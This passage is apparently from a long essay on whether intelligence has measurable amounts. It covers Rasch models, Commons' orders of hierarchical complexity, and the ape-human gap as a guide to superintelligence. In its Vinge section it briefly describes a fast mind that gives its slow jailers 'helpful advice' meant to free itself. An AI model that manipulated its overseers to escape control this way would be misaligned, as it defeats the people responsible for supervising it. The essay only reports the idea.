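So the low group must do better on the easy problem than the high group does on the hard one, and it does, by 50% to 27%. This requirement is called double cancellation, after the two terms that drop out.

Suppose instead that the high group had solved the hard problem 55% of the time. Every group would still do better on easier problems, and abler groups would still do better on every problem, so the order would be intact. But because 55% is more than 50%, no amounts of ability and easiness could add up to produce this table. A heterogeneous order might look like this if, for example, the high group knew a method that made hard problems much easier but hardly helped with the others.

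A single small table is weak evidence, however. When the rows and columns are already in order, the nine percentages can be ranked in 42 ways, and only six of those violate double cancellation. Even if ability had no amounts and every ranking were equally likely, the table would pass six times in seven. Larger tables bring further conditions, beginning with triple cancellation. Michell also points out that the only comparisons that count as evidence for amounts are those between an abler person on a harder problem and a less able person on an easier one, because an order alone doesn't determine which of the two should do better.

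These conditions are even harder to test on real answers, because people guess and make slips, so a condition can fail by chance. Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, improved a statistical method that allows for such errors and applied it to a reading test designed to have equal intervals. According to *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, researchers in education and psychology often assume that their scales have equal intervals but rarely check.

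Andrew Kyngdon tested the conditions on data from Lexile, an American scale that rates both readers and texts. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the data met the conditions only after he rearranged the table in a way that contradicted Lexile's own difficulty ratings. This is evidence against equal intervals on one reading scale, but only weak evidence about reasoning or intelligence in general.

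### The Rasch model and its two scales

Many modern tests rely on item response models, which give a person's chance of solving a problem from the person's ability and the problem's difficulty. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published one of the simplest in 1960. If a is the person's ability and d the problem's difficulty, the chance of success is

P = e^(a−d) ÷ (1 + e^(a−d))

where e is about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. When ability is one unit higher, it is 2.718 ÷ 3.718, or 73%, and when it is two units higher, 88%. Only the difference between a and d matters, so ability and easiness add up as conjoint measurement requires. The percentages in the first table come from this formula, with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 and difficulties of 0, 1.5 and 3. Some scales for AI systems, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, use a model of the same family.

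The units look equal, but the formula can be rewritten, as Michell shows. Let A stand for e^a and D for e^d. Then

P = A ÷ (A + D)

which gives exactly the same chances as before:

| Ability of group | On the scale of a | On the scale of e^a | Chance on the easy problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Middle | 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| High | 2 | 7.4 | 88% |

The low, middle and high groups are equally spaced on the scale of a. On the scale of e^a, each group has 2.7 times as much ability as the one below, so the upper gap is 2.7 times as wide as the lower one. Both scales predict every answer equally well, so nobody can tell from the answers which gaps are really equal. Any other stretching of the scale would predict them equally well too, as long as the formula was changed to match.

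Each group's odds of solving any given problem, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are 2.7 times those of the group below, whichever scale one uses. If the model fits, this constant ratio is a real regularity in how people perform, but treating it as an equal difference in intelligence is a further decision.

Michell also finds it paradoxical that the Rasch model derives its unit of distance entirely from people's inconsistency, such as how often they fail at problems slightly below their level. If people never guessed or slipped, and solved every problem up to their ability and none beyond it, their answers would show only the order of people and problems, an arrangement known as a Guttman scale. In most sciences, removing error makes measurement more precise, but here it would make measurement impossible. Michell compares this with an astronomer who sees planets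 around a star through a haze but finds none there when the haze clears.

### Replies to Michell

Michell calls psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with mental tests, a "pathological science" because its practitioners accept a central hypothesis without testing it and don't acknowledge that they have done so. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, accept part of the criticism, agreeing that psychologists often add up correct answers and call the total a measurement without justifying it. Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, explains that adding up many answers may bring the totals closer to a bell curve but provides no way to compare differences.

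Borsboom and Mellenbergh defend item response models. Psychometricians test these models against data and regularly reject them. But each test assumes that ability is a quantity, that only one ability affects the answers, and that the formula has the right shape, so when a model fails, it is hard to know which assumption is wrong. Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that this is true of science in general, since a hypothesis can only be tested together with other assumptions.

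Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, answered that a scientist who is confident of the other assumptions can test the remaining one, that ability is a quantity. The textbooks he examined give many reasons why a model might fail, but never that ability isn't a quantity. Test makers also throw out problems that fit badly, so the good fit of the rest is weaker evidence. Most importantly, a model can fit even when there is only an order. For example, Trevor Bond and Christine Fox fitted the Rasch model to answers on tasks from Jean Piaget's theory of child development, in which the stages of thinking differ in kind.

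A failure of double cancellation wouldn't prove Michell right either. Borsboom and Mellenbergh hold that an ability exists independently of the tests for it, so it could be a quantity even if no set of problems had the additive pattern. They imagine a problem on which very intelligent people go wrong because they look for a more complicated answer than the examiner had in mind. These people would find it harder than some other problem that everyone else finds more difficult. Ability and easiness would then not combine additively, whether or not ability was a quantity.

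Hood (2013) also rejects the charge of pathology, arguing that psychometricians don't disregard evidence in the way Michell claims. But this defends how they work and leaves open whether ability is a quantity.

The American psychologist Arthur Jensen defended IQ as an interval scale in 1969 without relying on item response models. He argued that if intelligence follows a bell curve in the population, then scores that publishers have fitted to a bell curve have equal intervals. His evidence that intelligence follows a bell curve came from families. Children of parents with extreme IQs tend to be closer to the average than their parents, and Jensen argued that the gap shrinks by about the same proportion at every level of IQ, as it does with height. He would have expected the proportion to vary if a point meant more ability in one part of the scale than in another.

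Jensen's argument gives a reason to prefer the IQ scale to a stretched version of it, because the pattern of inheritance is simpler on the IQ scale. But the argument assumes that the pattern for intelligence itself is simple in the same way. It also applies only to the range of scores found in the families studied, so even if it is right within that range, it can't show what a point would mean far above the most able people.

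Even within the human range, the equal spacing of units depends on the model. In an earlier dissertation of the same title, Domingue (2012) found that using the Rasch model on answers that don't follow it places the scores of people of low ability too close together. The effect was small in his simulations of ordinary uses, such as comparing schools, but small distortions matter more when a scale is extended many times beyond the people it came from.

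### A hundred standard deviations above average

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hsu wrote in the magazine Nautilus that gene editing might one day produce people about 100 standard deviations (SDs) above average, with IQs of more than 1,000. At 15 points per SD, 100 SDs above average would be an IQ of 1,600.

Hsu started from the estimate that about 10,000 genetic variants each slightly raise or lower intelligence, and assumed that their effects add up. Some people have more favourable variants than others by chance, and one SD corresponds to roughly 100 variants, the square root of 10,000. John von Neumann, a mathematician whom Hsu places at perhaps six SDs, would have had about 600 more favourable variants than the average person. Someone with the favourable version of all 10,000 would be up to 100 SDs above average.

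Even if the method is sound, the number is very rough, because the estimate of 10,000 variants has large error bars and the result also depends on how common the unfavourable variants are. Hsu's preprint, *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), includes an example in which the average person carries 1,000 unfavourable variants and a person three SDs above average carries 900. At that rate, removing all 1,000 would add about 30 SDs, for an IQ of 550.

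Either number describes a person's intelligence only if the effects of the variants keep adding up far outside the range of living people. In Hsu's example, nearly everyone carries between 900 and 1,100 unfavourable variants, but the calculation extends to zero. He has some evidence that the effects might keep adding up that far. Relatives resemble one another roughly in proportion to the genes they share, as they would if effects added up. Breeders have also selected maize for high or low oil content for more than 100 generations, and the two strains now differ by about 32 SDs of the original population.

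But breeders can weigh the oil in maize, so they can measure how much it has increased without counting SDs. Intelligence has no such independent scale, so Hsu's number also requires that ability comes in amounts and that an SD is the same amount everywhere from the average person to the edited one. Without that, a count of SDs can only be a rank, and 100 SDs above average is absurd as a rank because, on a bell curve, fewer than one person in 10²⁰⁰⁰ would score that high.

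Equal intervals are also a matter of choice if the only evidence for them is a model like Rasch's, because the same answers fit the model equally well whether ability is expressed as a or as e^a. Suppose for simplicity that one SD equals one unit of a. The edited person would then be 100 units above average on the first scale, but would have about 10^43 times the average ability on the second.

*Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016), a hostile blog post, objects that Hsu has no idea what an IQ of 1,000 means, and adds that nobody really knows what an IQ of 100 means. The second claim goes too far, since 100 is by definition the average for a person's age. Hsu conceded the first point in Nautilus, where he wrote that it isn't clear whether IQ scores have any meaning in that range, but that such a person's ability would far exceed that of anyone who has ever lived. Without "far",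 this claim is only about order. It requires the combined effect of the genetic variants to put the edited person above everyone else, but their individual effects don't have to add up exactly.

### Which statements about gaps survive?

If intelligence has only an order, a machine can still be more intelligent than every person. We can also compare two gaps when one contains the other. If a machine is above the best human mathematician, and the mathematician is above the average person, then the machine is further above the average person than above the mathematician. But there is no answer to whether the gap between the machine and the mathematician is larger than the gap between the mathematician and the average person, because neither gap contains the other.

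That rules out Tim Urban's comparison between a machine's lead over us and our lead over the chimpanzee, along with claims that a system is "twice as intelligent" or that its intelligence is growing faster and faster.

Even if intelligence is only an order, gaps in performance on a particular task can be measured. One person may solve 88% of a set of problems and another 50%, or one may need an hour where the other needs a week. But a machine may be a thousand times as fast as a person at one task and only twice as fast at another, and a ranking by intelligence provides no way to combine the two figures into a single measure of how far apart they are.

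In *Does it Matter if Psychological Attributes Do Not Vary as Quantities?*, the psychologist Barrett proposes asking an expert witness how one could observe, point by point, the difference in intelligence between IQs of 120 and 130. Michell recommends describing what people know and which operations and strategies they can use, instead of giving them a number. We can describe a mind above ours in the same way, by naming the kinds of problem it can solve but no human can.

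## Are there distinct stages of thinking above the ordinary adult's?

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget divided mental development into stages that differ in kind. Infants deal with objects by acting on them, young children learn to represent objects with words and images, and schoolchildren can sort and rank familiar things. Adolescents begin to reason about possibilities, for example by changing one feature of a pendulum at a time to find which one sets its speed. He called this last stage formal operations.

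Other psychologists later proposed further stages that only some adults reach. Commons and Richards list more than a dozen such theories in *Four Postformal Stages*. Patricia Arlin thought adults go on from solving problems to finding them, while Jan Sinnott thought they learn to coordinate several frameworks, each valid from its own standpoint. Some of the theories add a single stage to Piaget's, and others add up to four.

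The American psychologist Michael Commons makes the most definite claim that such stages exist. His Model of Hierarchical Complexity ranks tasks in any subject by how they combine simpler tasks. A person's stage is the highest rank of task they complete. If Commons is right, some adults are one or more real stages above others, and a machine or another species could be higher still.

### How a task gets its order

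According to Commons, Li and colleagues (2014) in *Does the Model of Hierarchical Complexity Produce Significant Gaps between Orders*, a task is one order above others if it meets three conditions: its definition refers to two or more tasks of the order below, it organises those tasks, and it does so in a way that is not arbitrary.

Simple addition and multiplication are both order 7. Multiplication is repeated addition, but it isn't a higher order, because the additions can come in any sequence. Working out a × (b + c) is order 8. The solver has to add b and c before multiplying, or multiply a by each of them before adding, and other sequences give the wrong result. If h is the order of a task, the rule for combining tasks x and y is

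h(x with y) = h(x) + 1, if h(x) = h(y) and the arrangement matters

h(x with y) = the larger of h(x) and h(y), if the arrangement doesn't matter

Repeating the same operations more times therefore never raises a task's order. Multiplying two forty-digit numbers in one's head combines the same operations as multiplying two-digit numbers, so it has the same order, although hardly anyone can do it.

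The 2014 version of the model has 16 orders, numbered from 0 to 15. Formal reasoning is order 10, and the orders above it are systematic (11), metasystematic (12), paradigmatic (13), cross-paradigmatic (14) and meta-cross-paradigmatic (15). Orders are whole numbers by definition, so no task can fall between two of them, but the number of orders isn't settled. Commons and colleagues were "very confident" that no orders were missing below 15, yet a version Commons published with other co-authors that same year has 17, with the extra one near the bottom. The Finnish psychologist Eeva Kallio has questioned whether systematic reasoning is a separate stage from Piaget's last one.

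### One puzzle at several orders

In *Systematic and Metasystematic Reasoning*, Commons, Richards and Kuhn (1982) gave 110 university students four short stories and asked which were most alike, and why. In the stories, a president ranks three American states by value, a gambler ranks three casino chips, a diner ranks three dishes, and a jeweller compares the weights of three kinds of broken jewellery. Each character also ranks combinations, such as two chips against one.

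One student grouped the first three stories together because they are about people's opinions, whereas the jeweller's is about facts. Commons and colleagues scored this answer below formal reasoning because it ignores the rankings. Another student listed the rankings in each story and matched them one at a time, noticing, for example, that the president and the diner both prefer any three things to any two. This answer is formal reasoning because it deals with individual relations.

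Systematic reasoning means considering all the relations in a story together. The diner prefers curry with biryani to curry with paratha, and curry with paratha to biryani with paratha. But he also prefers biryani with paratha to curry with biryani. Each preference makes sense alone, and a reader has to consider all three together to see that they form a circle, so his pairs can't be ranked from best to worst.

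At the metasystematic order, the solver compares whole systems. If we replace the gold, silver and bronze chips in the gambler's story with a necklace, a pin and an earring, every ranking also holds in the jeweller's story. The two systems have the same structure, though one is about taste and the other about weight. The president's system has a different structure. He values Oregon and Washington equally, but values Washington with Indiana slightly more than Oregon with Indiana. Adding the same thing to both sides breaks the tie, which can't happen with weights.

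A paradigmatic task would require building a new framework out of several such comparisons. The students' puzzle didn't require this, but measurement theory might qualify, since Otto Hölder's conditions for a quantity apply to any ordering, whether of lengths, weights or preferences. A cross-paradigmatic task requires joining whole frameworks into a new field. Biologists did this when they combined the study of evolution with the study of how embryos develop.

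Raters often disagreed about which level an answer belonged to. One pair agreed on 76% of the answers they both scored, and another pair on 62%. A single order can also include achievements that seem to differ greatly in difficulty. Commons and colleagues give Einstein's equivalence principle, which connects the physics of gravity with that of acceleration, as an example of metasystematic reasoning. The puzzle about the four stories, on which students spent an average of an hour, belongs to the same order. So a person who reaches order 12 on one task may be far from reaching it on another.

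Macmillan's *Cognitive Development*, a textbook chapter, mentions data in which adults do not usually reach even formal operations. If that is right, order 10 is already above the average adult's level. The same chapter calls attempts to measure postformal thought "not very successful", because adults' thinking depends on much besides intellectual maturity.

### Gaps between problems

To test whether difficulty rises in steps from one order to the next, Commons, Li and colleagues wrote roughly 100 problems about removing stains from laundry. In each problem, test-takers see the results of earlier washes and predict whether a new wash will work.

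| Order | What the solver has to do |
|---|---|
| 7, primary | Repeat the result shown for a single ingredient |
| 8, concrete | Find the earlier wash with the same set of ingredients |
| 9, abstract | Work out which of two ingredients matters |
| 10, formal | Work out which of four ingredients matters, from six washes |
| 11, systematic | Work out which two of four ingredients matter, and whether the wash needs both or either |

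The 113 participants were volunteers aged 18 to 70 from online mailing lists, and over two thirds had a university degree. The researchers estimated how hard each problem was using the Rasch model, which places people and problems on one scale. The problems fell into five clusters in the predicted sequence, with no overlap. On average, the easiest problem of one order was 0.655 units harder than the hardest problem of the order below, while neighbouring problems within an order differed by only 0.03 to 0.08 units.

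These gaps are statistically clear but not very large. Someone with a 50% chance of solving the hardest problem of one order has a 34% chance of solving the easiest problem of the next. Typical problems of adjacent orders are about one and a half units apart, which lowers a 50% chance to 18%. In Tim Urban's staircase, by contrast, no one can solve a problem one step above their own.

The gaps may also come from the choice of problems. Problems within an order are close variants of one another, so we would expect them to be about equally hard. Problems from different orders differ in several ways at once. A formal problem has four ingredients and six earlier washes, while an abstract problem has two ingredients and three washes. The researchers didn't include a version with three ingredients, which might have fallen in the gap.

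Commons and colleagues have a partial answer from an earlier study, which used laundry, algebra, balance-beam and infinity problems. The order of a problem predicted its difficulty far better than the number of calculations it required. Once order was in the statistical model, the number of calculations explained at most another 2.5% of the variation in difficulty. But when two causes rise together, the variation they both explain is attributed to whichever enters the model first. A stronger test would make lower-order problems as long and laborious as possible and check whether they are still easier than short problems of the next order.

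In the laundry study, everyone got the problems in order from easy to hard, and the researchers counted missing answers as wrong. Anyone who gave up halfway therefore failed every later problem, which made the higher orders look harder than they were. But practice on the easy problems may have helped people with the hard ones.

Commons and colleagues also tested whether the orders are equally far apart, and found no significant departure from equal spacing. They admit that this can't prove the spacing equal, but report that shifting the orders by a quarter of a step or more made the predictions worse. Even perfectly equal spacing would hold only on the usual Rasch scale. On the e^a scale, which fits the answers just as well, each order would be about four and a half times as difficult as the one before.

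Commons and colleagues call the result an "equally spaced ordinal scale", not an interval scale, because an order 7 task and an order 8 task don't add up to an order 15 task. But Celsius is an interval scale, and its temperatures don't add up in this way either. If the orders were equally spaced, they would form an interval scale, and two steps above us would be exactly twice as far as one. The evidence for equal spacing covers only orders 7 to 11, which are all below the metasystematic order.

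### Do people come in steps?

Tasks that get harder in steps don't prove that people's abilities also come in steps. If a sports teacher sets high-jump bars at only 100, 120 and 140 cm, the pupils will fall into four groups, even if the heights they can jump vary smoothly. To show that the pupils' abilities come in steps, the teacher would have to set bars at many heights and find that hardly anyone's limit lay between, say, 105 and 115 cm.

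The analysis of the laundry study covered only the difficulty of the problems, but its chart also shows the participants. The four largest groups fall exactly in the four gaps between orders. These people solved most problems up to one order and few beyond it, as the theory predicts. But anyone who stopped answering when a new kind of problem began would appear in the same place, so the groups could reflect either real steps in ability or a loss of patience. About a quarter of the participants scored above the middle of the systematic problems. That share is probably too high for the general population, because so many of the participants had degrees.

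A 2005 study by Theo Dawson-Tunik, Commons and two colleagues comes closer to testing people. According to Rufus Pollock's notes on the study, *The Shape of Development*, it pooled about 750 cases from earlier research in which people of all ages discussed moral dilemmas. At any one time, a person's arguments should be spread over several levels if development is smooth, but should mostly belong to a single level if it comes in stages, except while the person is switching between two. The study found evidence for stages and for plateaus between the changes.

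This is better evidence than the gaps between problems, but the scoring could produce part of the pattern. Raters gave each passage a whole-number level. If a person's arguments really ranged from 10.1 to 10.4 on a continuous scale, they would all be scored as 10, and the person would seem to stay on a plateau until the arguments passed 10.5. *Using the Rasch model to validate stages of understanding* (2005) has a similar problem. It reports a break between stages in how students understand energy, but the scorers had already sorted the students' performance into five levels.

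The model puts tasks in a single order, but it doesn't assign each person a single stage. Commons accepts that people usually perform at different stages in different subjects, so a lawyer might compare whole legal systems but reason about chemistry one variable at a time. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), which sorts the abilities of language models into layers, likewise notes that current accounts of human development describe overlapping paths that vary by subject, instead of one fixed sequence.

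Taxometric analysis is a more direct way to look for steps between people. As *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* explains, the psychologist Paul Meehl and his co-workers developed it to find out whether a trait divides people into separate kinds or varies continuously. Suppose that people who can compare whole systems are a separate kind, and that three tests each distinguish them imperfectly from everyone else. People with very low scores on the first test are nearly all of one kind, and people with very high scores are nearly all of the other, so within each of these groups, scores on the other two tests should hardly correlate. Among people with middling scores, the two kinds mix, and the other two tests should correlate strongly because one kind tends to do better on both. If the trait varied continuously, the correlation would not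 peak in the middle.

Researchers now usually simulate two sets of data, one in which people fall into separate kinds and one in which they vary continuously, and check which the real data resemble more. *Probing the overarching continuum theory* did this with children who have autism or ADHD. The comparison gives an index from 0 for a continuous trait to 1 for separate kinds, with values near 0.5 undecided. In *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents*, a value of about 0.32 counted as strong support for a continuous trait.

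In 2020 Nick Haslam and colleagues pooled 317 findings of this kind from 183 articles. Findings of a continuous trait outnumbered findings of separate kinds by five to one, and older studies that lacked simulated comparisons were much more likely to report separate kinds. But the articles dealt with personality and mental disorders, not intelligence or giftedness. *Categories or dimensions?*, a later review by Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026), covers autism, ADHD and language disorders. So there is a general reason to expect human abilities to be continuous, but there is no taxometric test of the stages Commons proposes.

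### Orders above any human

The rule for combining tasks has no upper limit. An order 16 task would coordinate at least two tasks of order 15, and an order 17 task at least two of order 16. This gives "two levels above us" a definite meaning without a unit for measuring the distance between levels, which few other theories of intelligence can do.

Specifying a task above the existing orders is much harder. A tester would need an example and a way to recognise a correct answer. Raters already often disagreed about the students' answers to the four stories, and critics find the descriptions of the highest existing orders too imprecise. *Genetic Engineering and the Speciation of Superions from Humans* (2008) describes a hypothetical genetically engineered species that might wipe us out, but the tasks it discusses are well within the existing orders. Understanding how the two species relate would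 be metasystematic, and finding a way for them to communicate that prevents our destruction would be paradigmatic.

The theory offers a reason why we might fail to understand a higher order. Commons and colleagues argued in 1982 that a statement about how two systems are related can't be reduced to statements made inside either of them. Someone who could reason only within one system couldn't express the comparison, much as Urban's chimpanzee can't express how a skyscraper came to be there. But following a comparison may be easier than discovering it. Physics students learn the equivalence principle every year, though few would have discovered it themselves. A mind at order 16 might teach us some of its results, even if we could never have reached them alone.

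A machine could also be far more capable than us without reaching a new order. If it solved systematic problems a million times as fast as any person, and with thousands of variables instead of four, its order would still be 11. The model leaves out speed, memory and the amount of information a mind can handle, and machines may differ from us most in these ways.

Different kinds of mind are also hard to compare because the order of a task can depend on who performs it. Commons and colleagues assign order 3 to a pigeon that tells two letters apart but order 6 to a human who does the same, since letters mean something to the human. A pocket calculator correctly works out a × (b + c), which is an order 8 task for a person, but their example of order 0 is a computer running a program, because the programmer has fixed every action in advance. To place a machine on the scale, we would therefore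 have to know how it arrives at its answers as well as which problems it can solve.

*Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) rated language models on a different scale of adult development, which describes how people relate to their values and to one another. It put Claude Opus 4.6 at stage 5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 at stage 4, and Claude Haiku 4.5 between stages 3 and 4. It lists comfort with paradox and reliance on inner principles among its reasons for the ratings. A model could learn to write that way from the many people who do, so the ratings are weak evidence of what order of problem it can solve.

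## Is there a further step above humans like the one from ape to human?

The difference between apes and humans is the most familiar candidate for a step between minds. Chimpanzees are among our closest living relatives, yet no chimpanzee has learned algebra, and more time to study would hardly help. If a step separates apes from humans, another might separate humans from something higher, as Tim Urban's staircase assumes. But the comparison supports this only if the difference between apes and humans is a step and whatever produced it could happen again.

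### A dog's mind at high speed

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) described two ways a mind could exceed ours. One, the weakly superhuman mind, thinks as a human does, only faster. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. In the time they take to do a minute's thinking, he has nearly two years to plan. Vinge had little doubt that, after some years of planning, the prisoner could offer them "helpful advice" that would also set him free.

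Strong superhumanity is more than speed. Vinge found it hard to say exactly what it would be like, so he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would pass in under nine hours, and the dog would presumably still not understand fractions. Vinge added that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might change the result. He thought most speculation about superintelligence dealt with the weak kind, and that the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow.

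The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar division in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), with three forms according to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary written for a reading group. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is best at work they can divide up. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, though it may be no better or faster at the things humans can do. Speed and the number of minds can both rise by any amount, so only quality is a candidate for a step like the one from ape to human. Quality is also the hardest to measure. The summary points out that someone ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but that it isn't obvious what ten times the quality would mean.

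Bostrom also separated a mind's direct reach, the tasks it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which includes tasks it could do by first creating a different kind of mind. He thought the three forms had the same indirect reach, since each could eventually produce the others. The comparison with the dog fails here, because no amount of thinking would let a dog work out how to rewire its brain to match ours, but a human with a million years to think might work out how to rewire their own. If Bostrom is right, enough human thinking could produce a strongly superhuman mind.

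### Lem's zones of silence

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined levels of mind in great detail. His *Golem XIV*, published in English in *Imaginary Magnitude*, consists largely of lectures by a fictional supercomputer called Golem, which rates the human brain at zero and animals' brains below zero. Golem says that if someone steadily enlarged a human brain, its IQ would climb to 200, 300 and 400 before it entered a "zone of silence". Further growth there does harm, because the brain can no longer work as the weaker mind it was and can't yet work as the stronger one it would become. Only a complete restructuring gets it through the zone, and evolution can't provide one because an animal whose mind has stopped working doesn't survive.

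More zones lie above, though Golem doesn't know how many. Golem has passed the first. Another computer, Honest Annie, has passed the second, and humans can no longer hear anything from her. Golem can, but communicating with her is about as hard for Golem as communicating with Golem is for humans. Each zone has more than one way through, so minds that have passed the same zone may take quite different forms. A mind can't tell beforehand whether a route will take it through a zone or trap it there, because it can describe itself only with the means available at its own level.

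Unlike Urban, Lem gives a reason why levels of intelligence might be separate steps with nothing in between. He suggests that the designs between two levels don't work, just as half an arch doesn't stand. But *Golem XIV* is fiction, and Golem itself admits it doesn't know why intelligence should come in layers. In a comment on Lem.pl's *Golem XIV* page, Lem adopts many of Golem's views on the accidental creation of humans, but doesn't mention the layers.

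The gap between apes and humans can't be a zone of silence, because our ancestors crossed it over several million years, and every generation on the way had minds that worked well enough to raise the next.

### Degree or kind?

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin concluded that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, great as it is, is one "of degree and not of kind". He thought the gap in mental power between a lamprey and an ape was much wider than the gap between an ape and a human, but that countless gradations filled the wider gap. He had no way to compare the sizes of the two gaps, but his argument depends only on the gradations.

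Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, agree that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps but argue for a deep break between the human mind and those of other living animals. In their view, animals are good at learning relations they can perceive, but only humans can compare the relations themselves, regardless of what the related things look like. A preschool child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

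Researchers often study this ability with a matching task. After seeing two identical objects (AA), the animal should choose BB over CD. After seeing two different objects (EF), it should choose GH over JJ. Apes, baboons and even pigeons have passed versions of the task. But Penn and colleagues argue that an animal could pass by judging how varied each display looks, without any idea of sameness or difference.

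An experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues in 2001 supports this explanation. Two baboons and two people learned to match displays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. The researchers then reduced the sample to two icons. The people did about as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons were the same, but when the icons differed, they fell to the level of guessing. One measure of variety is entropy, which for n different icons is

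entropy = log₂ n

A set of sixteen different icons has an entropy of 4, a set of two different icons has an entropy of 1, and a set of identical icons always has an entropy of 0. An animal that judges variety therefore finds it much harder to tell two different icons from identical ones than to tell sixteen different icons from identical ones, while the number of icons hardly matters to someone who has the concept "different".

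The journal printed the paper with many replies. Most of them opposed it vigorously, and several pointed to flexible reasoning about relations in dolphins and birds (Bownds, 2008, *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?*). Wasserman (2008, *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*) observed that nobody yet knows which early experiences lead to relational thought in humans, and that animals given those experiences might show more of it. Lupyan (2008, *Taking symbols for granted?*) found the evidence about animals convincing but asked whether the difference comes from external systems of symbols, such as language, rather than from the brain alone.

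Thomas Suddendorf's reply, *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), argues that there only seems to be a discontinuity between humans and apes because all the hominids closely related to us are extinct. If *Homo erectus* and the australopithecines were still alive, psychologists could test them, and might find that ability rises smoothly from apes to humans. A gap between surviving species reflects which species died out, and doesn't show that minds in between are impossible. Likewise, if engineers built one machine slightly more able than people and another vastly more able, the gap between the two machines would reflect what the engineers had chosen to build.

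Even Penn and colleagues write that human and animal minds differ in the *degree* to which they approximate a system that works with symbols. The evidence therefore shows a large gap, perhaps with an abrupt effect on what an animal can do, but it doesn't rule out minds in between.

### Small children and apes

If humans differed from apes only in having more general mental ability, they should do better at every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same 16 tasks to children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as it moved, comparing quantities and choosing a suitable tool. The social tasks included following someone's gaze, understanding a hint and copying a solution.

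| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 105 | 106 | 32 |
| Average age | 2.5 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| Correct on physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Correct on social tasks | 74% | 33 to 36% | 33 to 36% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall. Chimpanzees were better at using a stick to reach a reward, adding quantities and following a reward that changed places, while children were better at judging causes, for instance from the noise a reward made inside a container. In the social tasks, the children were right about twice as often as either kind of ape.

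Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special social skills that appear early and let children learn what their group already knows. If so, most of the abilities that set adult humans apart come from culture. Michael Tomasello, one of the researchers, had written with Hannes Rakoczy in 2003 that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have adult mental skills not very different from those of other great apes. Penn and colleagues disagree, holding that the difference runs deeper than language or culture can explain, and nobody can carry out the experiment that would settle the question.

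The results in the table are weaker evidence against a general advantage than they look. Small children matched chimpanzees four times their age, which we would also expect if humans learned everything faster. The children had already been using language for about a year. The experimenters were human, so the social tasks required apes to understand a member of another species. The percentages depend partly on guessing, since a guess had a one in two chance of success on some tasks and none on others. Still, the children's lead over the chimpanzees was far from uniform, which makes it hard to describe as a distance on a single scale.

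History gives another reason to think that culture explains much of the gap. For most of our species' existence, nobody could read, do algebra or build anything taller than a hut, yet as far as anyone knows, people then had brains much like ours. The skyscraper in Urban's example is also beyond any one person. Building it takes thousands of people with tools and institutions, so the example compares a chimpanzee with a whole civilisation.

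### A leap that can happen only once

The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that comparing humans with chimpanzees misleads us about what could lie above humans. He describes two leaps from zero to one. Humans have a symbolic language for expressing and developing complex ideas, which chimpanzees lack, and they improve on the inventions of earlier generations, which no other animal does. A species that has physics can improve it, but it can't go from no physics to physics a second time. Vinding adds that both leaps happened mostly between early and modern humans, through culture, so we shouldn't expect a better brain in a single machine to produce a similar leap.

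Vinding also quotes the economist Robin Hanson's reply to the claim that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson said that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem unable to understand anything abstract, whereas we have sciences of minds and computers. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Vinding quotes too, considers the extreme case of a computer built around a star. We can already say how much it could calculate over the star's lifetime, and that the speed of light would delay messages between it and others like it.

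But we can know these limits on the machine without understanding what it thinks, just as someone who can't read Greek can still work out how many letters fit in a Greek library. Hanson and Naam show that we wouldn't be as lost as the goldfish, but not that we could follow the machine's reasons.

Vinding's list also comes from people who have already made both leaps. Before language existed, nobody could have named it as what was missing, so our failure to think of another such leap is only weak evidence that none exists. The companion website to If Anyone Builds It accepts that artificial minds could have their own complications and limits, but says a qualitative gap could still open between them and us because brains have limitations that machines don't share.

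A better reason to think the leap can't happen again is that once an ability can be applied to its own results, any further step may only be more of the same ability. A child who knows the numbers only up to three makes a leap when she learns the rule for naming the next number. After that, larger numbers take longer to reach but require no new rule. Comparing relations may work similarly. A mind that can treat a relation as a thing can also compare relations between relations, and so on for as long as its memory allows.

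### Can one mind understand everything?

The theory of computation contains a clear example of such an ability. Suppose a machine has to check that each opening bracket in a text has a closing partner, and the brackets can be nested to any depth. A machine with a small fixed memory will fail on some texts because it loses count. With an unlimited supply of paper to write on, the right machine can check every text, and it can also compute anything that any known kind of computer can. Faster parts would shorten the wait but wouldn't let it compute anything new. In this sense, unlimited memory brings a step in kind, and there is no known step above it.

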